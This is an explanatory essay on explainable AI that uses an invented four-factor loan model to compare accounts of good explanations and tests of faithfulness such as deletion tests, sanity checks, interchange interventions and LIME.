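# Simple, faithful and interactive explanations of AI decisions, and how these demands conflict

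## Two accounts of a good explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied hand-written rules and could explain their conclusions by listing the rules they had used. Interest declined, then returned in the 2010s, by which time most of the systems that needed explaining no longer used hand-written rules.

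These AI systems contain a trained model, which is a function that takes in facts about a case, such as an applicant's income or the pixels of a photograph, and produces an output. A training procedure sets the numbers inside the function by fitting them to many past cases, so nobody writes down the rule that the model applies. In this literature, a "decision" is any such output, including the label on a picture. The explainer is the person or system that gives an explanation, and the explainee is the person who receives it.

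A black-box model is one whose workings the user cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are trade secrets. Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of arithmetic, are usually too complicated, and almost no one would understand one better if the millions of numbers inside it were published. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, is a trade secret because the company that owns it does not publish the formula. Publishing the formula would end the secrecy, but COMPAS might still be hard to understand because it has more than 130 inputs.

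There are two ways to avoid relying on an unexplained black box. The first is to use an inherently interpretable model instead, one simple enough to read directly, so that the model itself is the explanation. Rudin's example is a list of three if-then rules that predicts rearrest from age and number of past crimes, and she reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS. The second is post hoc explanation, which keeps the black box and explains it after training by some means other than reading it, often by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that such an explanation may not follow the true rationale of the prediction. It may therefore lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually caused the output.

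Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all cases. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* classifies post hoc methods as local or global. A rejected applicant will usually want a local explanation, while a regulator who suspects unfairness needs a global one.

### A loan model small enough to check

Suppose that a lender's model looks at four yes/no facts about an applicant: whether she has a stable job, whether her debt is low, whether her payment record is clean, and whether she has a guarantor, meaning someone who promises to repay if she does not. The lender and the model are invented. The model approves the loan if either of these holds:

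- the record is clean, and the applicant has a stable job or low debt;
- the applicant has a guarantor and low debt.

Four yes/no facts make 16 possible applicants, and the model approves 8 of them.

| | Stable job, low debt | No stable job, low debt | Stable job, high debt | No stable job, high debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean record, guarantor | approve | approve | approve | refuse (Ana) |
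| Clean record, no guarantor | approve | approve | approve | refuse |
| Flawed record, guarantor | approve | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Flawed record, no guarantor | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Ana has a clean record and a guarantor, but she has no stable job and her debt is high. The model refuses her. If the lender keeps the rule secret, the model is a black box to Ana, however simple it is. Anyone who has the table can check an explanation of her refusal against what the model does. Nobody can do this by eye for a neural network, which is why the example uses a toy model.

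### What people expect of an explanation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most research on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He thought these intuitions were a poor guide, because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user. He and two colleagues had already done what they called a light scan of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop. Four cited relevant social science, and one built a model on it.

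The complaint still holds. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a bibliographic database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported one. That figure is almost certainly too low, since the search would miss a user study that wasn't described in the expected words. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at one in five. Even by that higher figure, most explanation methods are published before any user has tried them.

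Miller's remedy was to survey more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The review, whose journal version appeared in 2019, covers everyday explanations of why a particular thing happened rather than scientific explanations of general laws. He chose this focus because earlier AI research suggested that users lose trust when they cannot make sense of particular decisions, whether or not they have a theory of the system as a whole.

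Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. To give one, the explainer first works out the causes and then conveys some of them to somebody. Printing out the full chain of causes completes only the first step, which Miller calls causal attribution. He argues that much of explainable AI had stopped there, and that this was often the easy part. He draws four findings about the second step from the literature.

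Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without mentioning the alternative. Miller calls the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

Explanations are also selected. Any event has many causes, and people neither give nor expect all of them. They pick one or two, influenced by known biases. Experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, which Miller reviews, give one reason to keep an explanation short. Participants had to predict the grades of a student named David after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about David weakened the effect of study time, so predicted grades rose for the David who studied 3 hours and fell for the one who studied 31. This stopped happening once participants learned that the experimenters had picked the facts at random, so people seem to assume that an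 explainer mentions each fact for a reason. A letter to Ana that mentioned her guarantor could lead her to make the same mistake, because the guarantor has no bearing on her refusal.

Miller's next point is that citing a statistic explains less to people than citing a cause. Its label, "Probabilities probably don't matter", overstates this, since Miller accepts that the truth and likelihood of an explanation matter. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be content to hear that most of the class scored about 50%. A reason for the class's low marks would be better, and a reason for her own mark better still. Ana would be in the same position if the lender told her that the model refuses most of the possible applicants with high debt (six of the eight), because she wants to know about her own case.

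Lastly, explanations are social, because the explainer fits them to what the explainee already seems to know. Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave people a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to a partner. Some believed the partner already knew about George's character, and others believed the partner knew the circumstances of the fight. Both groups tended to cite whatever they thought the partner had not heard. No single text could have served both partners equally well, and Miller concludes that in many settings an explaining system will have to be interactive.

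He illustrates this with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. A user asks why it labelled an image a spider rather than a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs, where a beetle has six. When asked how it knows there are eight, it highlights the legs in the picture. When asked how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it points to the examples it learned from. The user then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that its job is only to classify arthropods. These similar-looking questions concern, in turn, the categories, the detection of legs, the training, and the purpose of the program.

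Miller says that the dialogue is idealised. One important idealisation is that the program counts legs, which is why it can report having done so. A neural network trained on pixels may contain nothing that corresponds to a leg count. For such cases, Miller proposes a second, more abstract model alongside the first, used only to explain it, and he grants that this may be an approximation. If so, as with any surrogate, its account might not match what the original model did.

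Most of the experiments Miller collects are about people explaining things to other people. To apply the results to machines, he relies on Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them as from each other. This prediction is plausible, but it needs testing with users. Researchers have mostly accepted it. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, published in 2026, still takes its requirements from Miller's review.

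### What lets a user predict and correct a model

Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, started instead from the errors that AI systems make. He told Davey (2017), in *Explainable AI*, that the aim was to find mistakes in a system's reasoning, understand why it makes them, and work towards correcting them. In 2019, *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, published a paper by Weld and his colleague Gagan Bansal.

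*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) illustrates why intelligibility matters with a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. This pattern was real, probably because asthma patients with pneumonia tend to get prompt and aggressive treatment. But the model would badly underestimate the risk for an asthmatic who had not yet had that treatment, and its high accuracy on test data did not reveal this. The problem came to light because the model was inherently interpretable, adding up separate contributions from single factors and pairs of factors. A doctor could see that asthma wrongly lowered the predicted risk and set its contribution to zero.

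They therefore propose that a model is intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to an input will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. They prefer this to an older criterion, simulatability, which requires that a person can predict the output itself. Anyone who can work out every output can also work out the effect of every change, but a person can know the effect of a change without being able to work out the output. For example, a program might judge whether a film review is favourable by adding up a weight for each of several thousand words. Nobody could do the sum in their head, but the weight of a single word shows how far, and in which direction, removing it would move the score.

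The example makes the program look a little better than it should. A single weight shows how much the score changes, but whether the decision changes depends on how close the total already is to the threshold. Applicants usually care most about whether the decision changes. To understand how the loan model behaves in cases close to her own, Ana would have to know that a stable job alone would have got her the loan, that low debt alone would have too, and that losing her guarantor would have made no difference.

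European law now requires something similar. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing too low. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that she was entitled to an explanation that would enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* adds that she should be able to assess how changes in her data would affect the result, and that simply communicating an algorithm is not enough. The requirement about changes in her data is close to Weld and Bansal's criterion, and the one about algorithms agrees with Miller's point that laying out the causes does not by itself explain them to anyone.

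Weld and Bansal think interpretable models can compete with black boxes on accuracy when the data have a moderate number of meaningful features, and Rudin largely agrees. They differ over images, sound and text, where the features run into the millions. Weld and Bansal hold that existing interpretable models do much worse than neural networks on such data, and that post hoc explanation may be the only option. Rudin answers that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and that she has not yet encountered a high-stakes application that requires a complete black box. Her experience is wide, but it comes from criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, where the data are often tables of meaningful features, so it is weaker evidence about systems that read and write free text.

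For cases that do need a black box, Weld and Bansal argue that a good explanation should be both easy to understand and faithful, but that these two criteria "almost always conflict". A full trace of a large network is far too complex to follow, and any simplification leaves something out. Weld had told Davey that every explanation relies on simplifying assumptions, and that it is tricky to judge which are acceptable because different audiences want different levels of detail. He and Bansal propose letting the audience decide. The system gives a simple answer first, and users then "drill down" with further questions and requests for detail until they are satisfied.

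### Where the two accounts come apart

Weld and Bansal draw heavily on Miller's review. They take from it the contrast between fact and foil, the criteria for deciding which details to leave out, and the idea of explanation as a conversation. But Miller begins by asking what people expect when they ask why, whereas Weld and Bansal begin by asking what would let a user predict and control a system. An explanation can do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

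Suppose the lender writes to Ana, "We refused your application because your debt is too high." The sentence is short, gives a cause rather than a statistic, and answers the question she would naturally ask. It is also true, in that she would have got the loan if her debt had been low. Miller's findings give little reason to object to it. But Ana will probably conclude that this lender does not lend to people with high debt, which is false, and she may spend two years paying off her debt when a stable job would have been enough. The letter is therefore a poor explanation if we judge it by how well it helps her predict the model.

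A longer letter would fix this, and with four factors it would be only slightly less simple. The conflict between simplicity and faithfulness is clearest with four thousand factors, when Ana might not be able to understand any letter that still reported what caused the refusal.

The demand that an explanation be convincing can also conflict with the demand that it be faithful. Miller allows that, to win a user's trust, a less likely explanation that convinces may serve better than the true cause. A lender would have obvious uses for such an explanation, and Ana, who sees only the letter, could not tell it from an honest one.

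Interaction is supposed to help with both, since Ana can ask about her job, her guarantor, or what would happen if she paid off half of her debt. Whether it does depends on where the answers come from. If each answer accurately describes what the model does, her questions will bring her closer to understanding the rule. But a surrogate can answer follow-up questions as readily as the model can, and so can a system that has learned which answers people like. Ana might then keep asking until she is satisfied and still be wrong about why the model refused her.

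## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what caused the model's output. Checking it against the model requires knowing what the explanation claims, which is often unclear. The lender's letter to Ana, which gave her high debt as the reason, was true as a claim about her case but false as a claim about every applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, find the same ambiguity in technical explanations. A common kind highlights the words in a text that a model relied on. This can mean that the output would change without those words, or that those words alone would have produced it.

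### Properties that resemble faithfulness

A faithful explanation is both sound, meaning that everything it states is true of the model, and complete, meaning that it states everything that mattered. The letter to Ana is sound if she takes it as a claim about her own case only, but it is incomplete because it leaves out her stable job. A letter that gave all four facts about her as reasons for the refusal would be complete but unsound, since her clean record and her guarantor did not contribute to it. Shanklin and colleagues note that some authors use "completeness" or "fidelity" to mean faithfulness.

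Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation. If the lender blamed Ana's lack of savings, she would probably believe it, even though the model has no information about savings.

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model. The rule "approve anyone with a clean record" matches the loan model on 12 of the 16 possible applicants, so its fidelity is 75%. The rule "approve anyone with low debt" also scores 75%, although it uses a different fact. Yang, Du and Hu (2019) observe in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* that a surrogate usually works differently from the model it imitates. High fidelity is therefore only indirect evidence that a surrogate is faithful.

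A faithful explanation also doesn't have to be correct about the world. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, distinguishes faithfulness from truthfulness, which is agreement with the facts. If a clerk had entered too high a figure for Ana's debt and the model had refused her because of it, an explanation that cited high debt would be faithful to the model but false about Ana. Likewise, a faithful account of the pneumonia model had to include its dangerous mistake about asthma.

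### Why human judges cannot measure it

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language-processing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for testing faithfulness separately from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They complain that researchers often conflate the two or don't say which they are testing. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

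They also argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot reveal which ones are faithful. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so the ratings measure plausibility. Comparing the explanation with reasons people have written down has a similar flaw, because those reasons record how a person would do the task, and the model may have done it differently. When the model gets an answer wrong, a faithful explanation should differ from the reasons a competent person would give.

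Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions does not establish that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing, distrust the model when it was wrong, and do better at their task, even though the highlighted text had no special influence on the model's output.

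The argument about ratings applies only to models that nobody understands. Anyone who has the 16-row table can judge the letter to Ana. Researchers can likewise build models whose reasons they know and use them to check a test. But the argument seems right for models in ordinary use.

Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same scepticism to inherently interpretable models. Rudin prefers these models because they come with their own explanation, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this claim needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a mechanism that assigns a weight to each word a network reads. Some researchers treated the weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Such checks matter much more for a large network with one readable component than for Rudin's list of three if-then rules, since those rules are the whole model.

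### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, so they looked for the assumptions behind existing tests. They identified three, without endorsing any of them. All three do not hold for the loan model.

The "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It justifies using fidelity to measure faithfulness. It also implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with the same outputs.

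To see why this is wrong, suppose the lender has two programs. The rule program checks the record, job, debt and guarantor as the rule prescribes. The table program stores the 16 decisions and uses the four facts to look up the applicant's decision. The two programs agree on every applicant, so the rule has 100% fidelity to the table program. But the rule does not describe how the table program works, because that program never evaluates any condition about debt or guarantors. A method could therefore be right to explain the two programs differently.

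Some explanations are true of both programs. Ana would have got the loan if her debt had been low, whichever program the lender used, and that explanation may be enough for her. The difference between the programs matters to someone who wants to change the system. If the lender stops accepting guarantors, a programmer can delete one line of the rule program, but in the table program she has to find and overwrite the two entries where the guarantor made the difference. A typing error in a single table entry would also affect just one kind of applicant, which would surprise anyone who believed that the program applied the rule.

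Trained networks can give the same answers while using different numbers of internal units to compute them. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of internal units that carried the running answer in each network. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The counts depend on how reliably a set must carry the answer, and networks with different counts might still follow the same general method. But a description of one network's units would be wrong about many of the others, and testing the networks' accuracy would not reveal the error.

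A faithful explanation sometimes has to change even when the model's decision does not. Suppose a loan model approves an applicant on two grounds, her clean record and her guarantor. If her record were flawed, the model would still approve her, but only because of the guarantor, so a faithful explanation would no longer cite her record. This example contradicts the "prediction assumption", which holds that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers who rely on that assumption change an input slightly and object if the explanation changes when the output does not.

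Demanding stable explanations can also go wrong when features are correlated. Suppose that almost everyone in the lender's past data who had a steady job also had low debt. Training might then produce a model that relied on the job or one that relied on the debt, with little difference in accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a proof that no ranking of such correlated features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. One solution is to rank the correlated features as tied. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead compares explanations across a set of models. It allows two models' explanations to name different top features, provided each model is more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other's.

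The "linearity assumption" is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Heat maps, which score each word or pixel, need a similar assumption. In the loan model, the contributions depend on each other. Having a guarantor makes no difference to Ana's application, but for an applicant with a flawed record and low debt, having one determines the outcome.

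### Deleting the cited factor

The most direct test of faithfulness is to alter or delete the factor that the explanation cites, run the model again, and see whether the output changes. If the lender sets Ana's debt to low, the model approves her, which supports the letter's explanation. If the letter had blamed her guarantor, removing the guarantor would not have changed the refusal, and the tester would have rejected the explanation.

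For longer inputs such as texts, researchers usually measure how far the model's score moves, for instance the probability it gives to its answer. Write s(x) for the score on the full text x and R for the set of words that the explanation cites. Two common measures are:

- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where a large drop indicates that the model depended on the cited words;
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone), where a small drop indicates that the cited words were enough.

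A factor can matter even if deleting it doesn't change the decision. Ben, for example, has a flawed record, no guarantor, no stable job and high debt. The model refuses him, and it would still refuse him if any one of those facts were different. A tester who changed one fact at a time would conclude that none of them caused the refusal. The test can refute only the claim that a factor was decisive by itself.

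Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also favour opposite explanations. Suppose one letter cites Ben's flawed record and lack of a stable job, and another cites his flawed record and lack of a guarantor. If he put right both faults in the job letter, the model would approve him. If he put right both faults in the guarantor letter, he would be in Ana's position, and the model would refuse him. Comprehensiveness therefore favours the job letter, which gives Ben a way to get the loan. Sufficiency depends on what happens when the cited faults remain and everything else is put right. With a flawed record and no stable job, Ben can still get the loan if he has a guarantor and low debt. With a flawed record and no guarantor, he never can. Sufficiency therefore favours the guarantor letter, because the facts it cites were enough to guarantee his refusal.

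Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen between any two of three common measures: comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and a measure of whether importance scores predict changes in the output. They conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, and that the choice of test must depend on what the explanation is for.

American lenders must tell refused applicants the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in risk score among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares. In an example close to Ana's case, Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points to her risk score, but only in combination.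 Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend ranking factors by what each would change alone. When either of two faults is enough to incur the penalty, correcting just one changes nothing, so that rule would give neither any weight.

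Researchers who delete part of an input must also choose what to put in its place. The loan model's facts have only two values, so "not high debt" can only mean low debt. But a photograph with a grey square in it, or a sentence with half its words missing, may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output then changes, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the cited part. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that when researchers rank explanation methods by deletion tests, the ranking depends heavily on the filler they use.

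*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful explanation's scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a stated set of changes to the input. It also requires the model to have been trained on inputs with such changes. The second requirement helps designers who control the training, but an auditor who receives a finished model cannot impose it.

Even when deletion works well, it may not single out one explanation. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared three ways of scoring the inputs to a neural network that plans vehicle routes. Changing the top-scored input flipped the network's decision at similar rates for all three methods, within 0.02 of each other, yet the methods highlighted different kinds of information.

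### Randomising the model

A second kind of test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from output to input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the network's reasons should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

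Some methods passed, including the simplest, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using any model. The maps had looked convincing because outlines often coincide with the object in the picture.

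Failing a sanity check is strong evidence that a method cannot help anyone debug a particular model. Passing shows only that the explanation varies with the model, and it could still be wrong every time. Failures also need careful interpretation, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images, and that Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

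The same check has since revealed a problem with a newer technique, sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into thousands of candidate features. A second language model then describes each feature in words, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this process on trained models and on copies with random weights, and in many settings the scores were similar. The features from random models tended to respond to one or a few particular words, whereas those from trained models became more varied in the later layers. So the descriptions may well have been accurate in both cases, but a high score did not show that a feature had anything to do with what the model had learned.

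### Intervening on an internal state

Neither deletion nor randomisation can distinguish the rule program from one that behaves identically but works differently. To do that, a tester has to change the program's internal state. Suppose someone trains a small neural network on the 16 loan decisions and proposes that it applies the rule. One step of the rule checks whether the applicant has a stable job or low debt. If the network also performs that step, some group of its units must hold the answer, which is no for Ana. The tester runs the network on an applicant with a stable job, copies the activity of those units, and pastes it into a run on Ana. Because Ana's record is clean, the network should now approve her if the proposal is right. If it still rejects her, the proposal is wrong about those units.

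*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) formally defines this procedure as an interchange intervention. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, scores faithfulness by the proportion of swaps that give the predicted output.

Interventions can also reveal when explanations from other methods are unfaithful. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined SHAP, a widely used method that divides an output among the features that contributed to it. The researchers adjusted 116 internal features and compared the effects with SHAP's scores. In one setup, the scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with how much each feature mattered and almost none with the direction in which it pushed the output.

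More than one explanation can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to report whether exactly one of two inputs was true. It was small enough for them to try every possible location for each step of a candidate algorithm. They tested two incompatible algorithms, and both passed every swap, each in several different places. Larger networks may behave differently, but they are too big to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues consider accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. This is close to Weld and Bansal's standard, and it would mean no longer claiming to have found the one true explanation.

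He and colleagues respond to the same difficulty by making narrower claims. They work out when a finite number of interventions can establish a claim about a network's mechanism with a known risk of error, and roughly how many are needed. In seven language models, they registered 223 claims in advance and certified 220. A typical claim is that some set of at most three components carries the answer, which is far less than a full explanation.

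### Whether the tests can be trusted

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an earlier finding by Tomsett and colleagues that popular faithfulness tests agree only weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one test is often ranked lowest by another. It advises researchers to use several tests and publish the disagreements. This is sensible, but Ben's two letters show that some disagreements will remain even if every test works perfectly.

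Researchers can better check these tests by running them on models whose reasons they already know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* for explanations that language models give in words. For example, researchers might edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first copy. A good test should therefore score the Berlin explanation higher than the London one on that copy, which random scoring would do half the time.

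None of the seven tests did significantly better than chance on every combination of the two models and four tasks, and none did so on questions that took several steps of reasoning. The most reliable test, which rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether its answer stays the same, was right in 51% to 61% of cases, significantly better than chance in only five of the eight combinations. Another, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 82% on one model and 28% on the other for the same fact-checking task. Some tests scored close to zero, but these scores overstate how badly they did. The tests give only a yes or a no, so they often give both explanations the same verdict, and the scoring counts a tie as a failure.

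The edits may not always have worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on a task about analogies. Poor results on the analogy task may therefore reflect failed edits rather than bad tests, but failed edits are less likely to explain poor results on fact-checking. The two main models were small, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, though four of the tests showed no consistent improvement on versions with up to 72 billion.

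Without a model whose reasons are known, researchers can only compare tests of faithfulness with one another. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) does this, and states that it measures agreement between tests and does not verify that any of them is valid. Even close agreement would not show that the tests are valid, since they could all share a flaw.

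### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg expected results of this kind. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and must differ from that reasoning on some inputs. A researcher who looks hard enough can therefore find a counterexample to any method. They call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

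Their argument is convincing for an explanation of a large model's behaviour as a whole, but weaker for a limited claim about one decision. The statement that Ana would have got the loan if her debt had been low leaves out most of the rule, but it is true. Leaving out information makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unsound. It therefore seems reasonable to accept degrees of completeness but insist that whatever the lender tells Ana is true.

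*Causal Abstraction* (2023) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, but adds that some uses may need an explanation that is perfectly faithful over a certain range of inputs. An average score can hide whether an explanation meets that standard. A method that correctly explains the decisions for 95% of applicants doesn't help Ana if she is among the other 5%, unless someone can tell her that she is.

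### Two hard cases

Suppose that a clerk who knows nothing about the model sends every refused applicant the letter that blames high debt. The model refuses 8 of the 16 possible applicants, and low debt would have changed the decision for 4 of them, including Ana. Her letter is faithful by the definition, though incomplete, because high debt helped to cause her refusal, but it is true only by luck. The clerk's method is flawed because it would produce the same letter whatever the model did. A deletion test on Ana's letter would not reveal this flaw, but replacing the model with a random one would, since the letters would stay the same. The edge detector in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment is a real example, since it could mark the part of a picture that seemed relevant to the classifier's answer without consulting the classifier. Anyone who relies on an explanation needs to know how the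 explainer arrived at it, as well as whether it is true.

A person's explanation can be sincere without being faithful, because people can be wrong about why they made a decision. Suppose a loan officer refuses Ana and sincerely says that the reason was her debt. The officer's files show that she regularly approves people from her own town with the same debt and refuses outsiders who are otherwise no different. Her explanation is plausible, and debt is a respectable reason to refuse a loan, but the explanation is unfaithful because she would have approved Ana, despite the debt, if Ana had come from her town. Giving the officer pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's town might reveal this, whereas asking her again would not.

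The officer might start to apply the reason she gave and refuse everyone with high debt, wherever they come from. Her explanation would then predict her later decisions well, but it would still be false about why she refused Ana.

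## Whether an explanation can be both simple and faithful

The conflict that Weld and Bansal describe depends on two premises. The first is that a complete trace of a large network's prediction is too complex to understand, and the second is that any simplification of the trace makes it less faithful. If both are true, no explanation of such a network can be both easy to understand and fully faithful.

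An explanation might be both simple and faithful in two ways. A small model's complete trace may be short enough to read without simplification, or a simplification might leave out parts of the trace without misreporting the rest. Many researchers in the 2010s instead accepted that simplicity and faithfulness conflict, and tried to calculate the best compromise.

### Putting a price on complexity

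Suppose an analyst can query the loan model but cannot read its rule, and wants a surrogate for it. She scores each candidate surrogate by the share of the 16 applicants for whom its decision differs from the model's, plus a penalty p for each factor it uses, and picks the one with the lowest score.

| Factors cited | Applicants matched by the best rule | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 of 16 | 1/2 |
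| 1 | 12 of 16 | 1/4 + p |
| 2 | 12 of 16 | 1/4 + 2p |
| 3 | 14 of 16 | 1/8 + 3p |
| 4 | 16 of 16 | 4p |

If p is below 1/12, the full four-factor rule scores best. Between 1/12 and 1/4, a single factor scores best, and above 1/4 the analyst does best to cite no factor and predict the same decision for everybody. Citing two or three factors never scores best. As she raises p past 1/12, the explanation therefore drops directly from four factors to one, and its fidelity drops from 100% to 75%.

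This is unfortunate for Ana, because one of the three-factor rules would serve her well: "approve anyone who has a clean record and either a stable job or low debt". It correctly predicts her refusal and what the decision would be if any one of her four facts were different. It is wrong only for people with a flawed record, a guarantor and low debt.

The low-debt and clean-record rules are equally faithful to the model overall, so overall faithfulness doesn't settle which single factor to cite either. But the clean-record rule would approve Ana, whom the model refuses, so it cannot explain her refusal.

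LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deals with this problem by giving most weight to cases that resemble the one it is explaining. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. To explain a decision about a text, LIME deletes random subsets of the words, runs the black box on each altered text and records the outputs. It then fits a simple model to those outputs, usually a weighted sum with one weight per word, and shows the user the words with the largest weights. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

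L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

Here f(z) is the black box's output for an altered input z, and g(z) is the surrogate's. The factor π(z) shrinks as z becomes less like the original, so errors on distant inputs carry little weight. Ω(g) is the penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues ruled out any explanation with more than K words in their experiments, so the penalty acted as a cap on length.

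Ana's case is small enough to work through using all 16 applicants instead of a random sample. Her own case has weight 1, and each other applicant's weight is divided by three for every fact on which they differ from her. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the best-fitting sum starts at 0.13. It adds 0.75 for low debt and 0.56 for a stable job, and subtracts 0.25 for a flawed record and 0.06 for having no guarantor. A total above one half predicts approval.

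The two faults that caused Ana's refusal have the largest weights, and her guarantor, which made no difference, has almost no weight. If all 16 applicants had counted equally, debt and record would each have had a weight of 0.5, and job and guarantor 0.25 each. The explanation fits Ana because it counts applicants similar to her more.

The sum predicts the right decision for 14 of the 16 applicants. The two it gets wrong have low debt, a flawed record and no guarantor, and differ from Ana on at least three facts. These errors matter if someone applies Ana's explanation to someone else. Ben, who has all four faults, would wrongly conclude from it that paying off his debt would get him the loan.

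The sum has another defect, which does affect Ana. It cannot show that either a stable job or low debt would have been enough. Each adds to her total, so she might think she should aim for both. A surrogate with a different form avoids this: "If her debt is low, approve. If not, approve only if she has a stable job." This rule uses only two facts and is right about every applicant with a clean record. Changing the form of an explanation can therefore make it somewhat more faithful without making it longer.

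### What has become of LIME and its relatives

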